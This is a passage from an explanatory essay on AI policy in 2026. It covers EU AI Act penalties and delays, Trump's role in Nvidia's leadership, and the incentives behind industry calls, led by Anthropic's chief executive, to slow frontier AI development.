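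The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, so a company with revenue of $100 billion could owe $3 billion. The law applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, including European ones. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay eases the burden on businesses, as one would expect from a regulator that wants AI investment.

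Huang resigned from Nvidia in November during the scandal, and Trump helped secure his return as chief executive on 23 November, according to The Straits Times. This was the most direct intervention in a company so far. Huang had long argued against strict chip controls and wants to sell more chips to China, so Trump was supporting an opponent of a policy that his own Treasury had just tightened. The episode shows how much informal influence a president can have over the world's most important chip company.

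### The companies' calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

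Leading companies have a reason to want everyone to slow down, because if all developers must stop at their present level, the leader keeps its position without paying for it. Testing and security rules also cost small companies more relative to their size. An agreement to slow down would also have made Anthropic's lead look safer to investors as its share sale approached.

A slowdown helps the leader if followers would otherwise catch up by copying, as they have in the market for AI models, but it helps the followers if research feedback is strong enough to widen the lead. If METR's estimates are right, Anthropic's models have been improving faster than those of other developers, so the company might give up more than its competitors in a slowdown. A company that slowed down alone would risk being overtaken by its followers.

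The details of a slowdown would also affect who gained from it. A limit on the computing power used for the largest training runs would restrict the leading companies first and let smaller ones continue, while requiring every developer to pay for the same expensive tests would burden smaller companies more. Independent evaluators fall somewhere in between, because they cost money but could also tell competitors and governments whether a company was quietly using its best models to speed up its own research.

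Without government backing, nothing stops a company that disagrees with a joint slowdown from carrying on. Trump ruled out that backing in September when he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His position leaves companies free to compete, and it is what one would expect of a government that believes it is in a race. Chinese companies are outside any agreement among American ones, so the more seriously American officials take the rivalry with China, the harder it becomes for American companies to slow down together.
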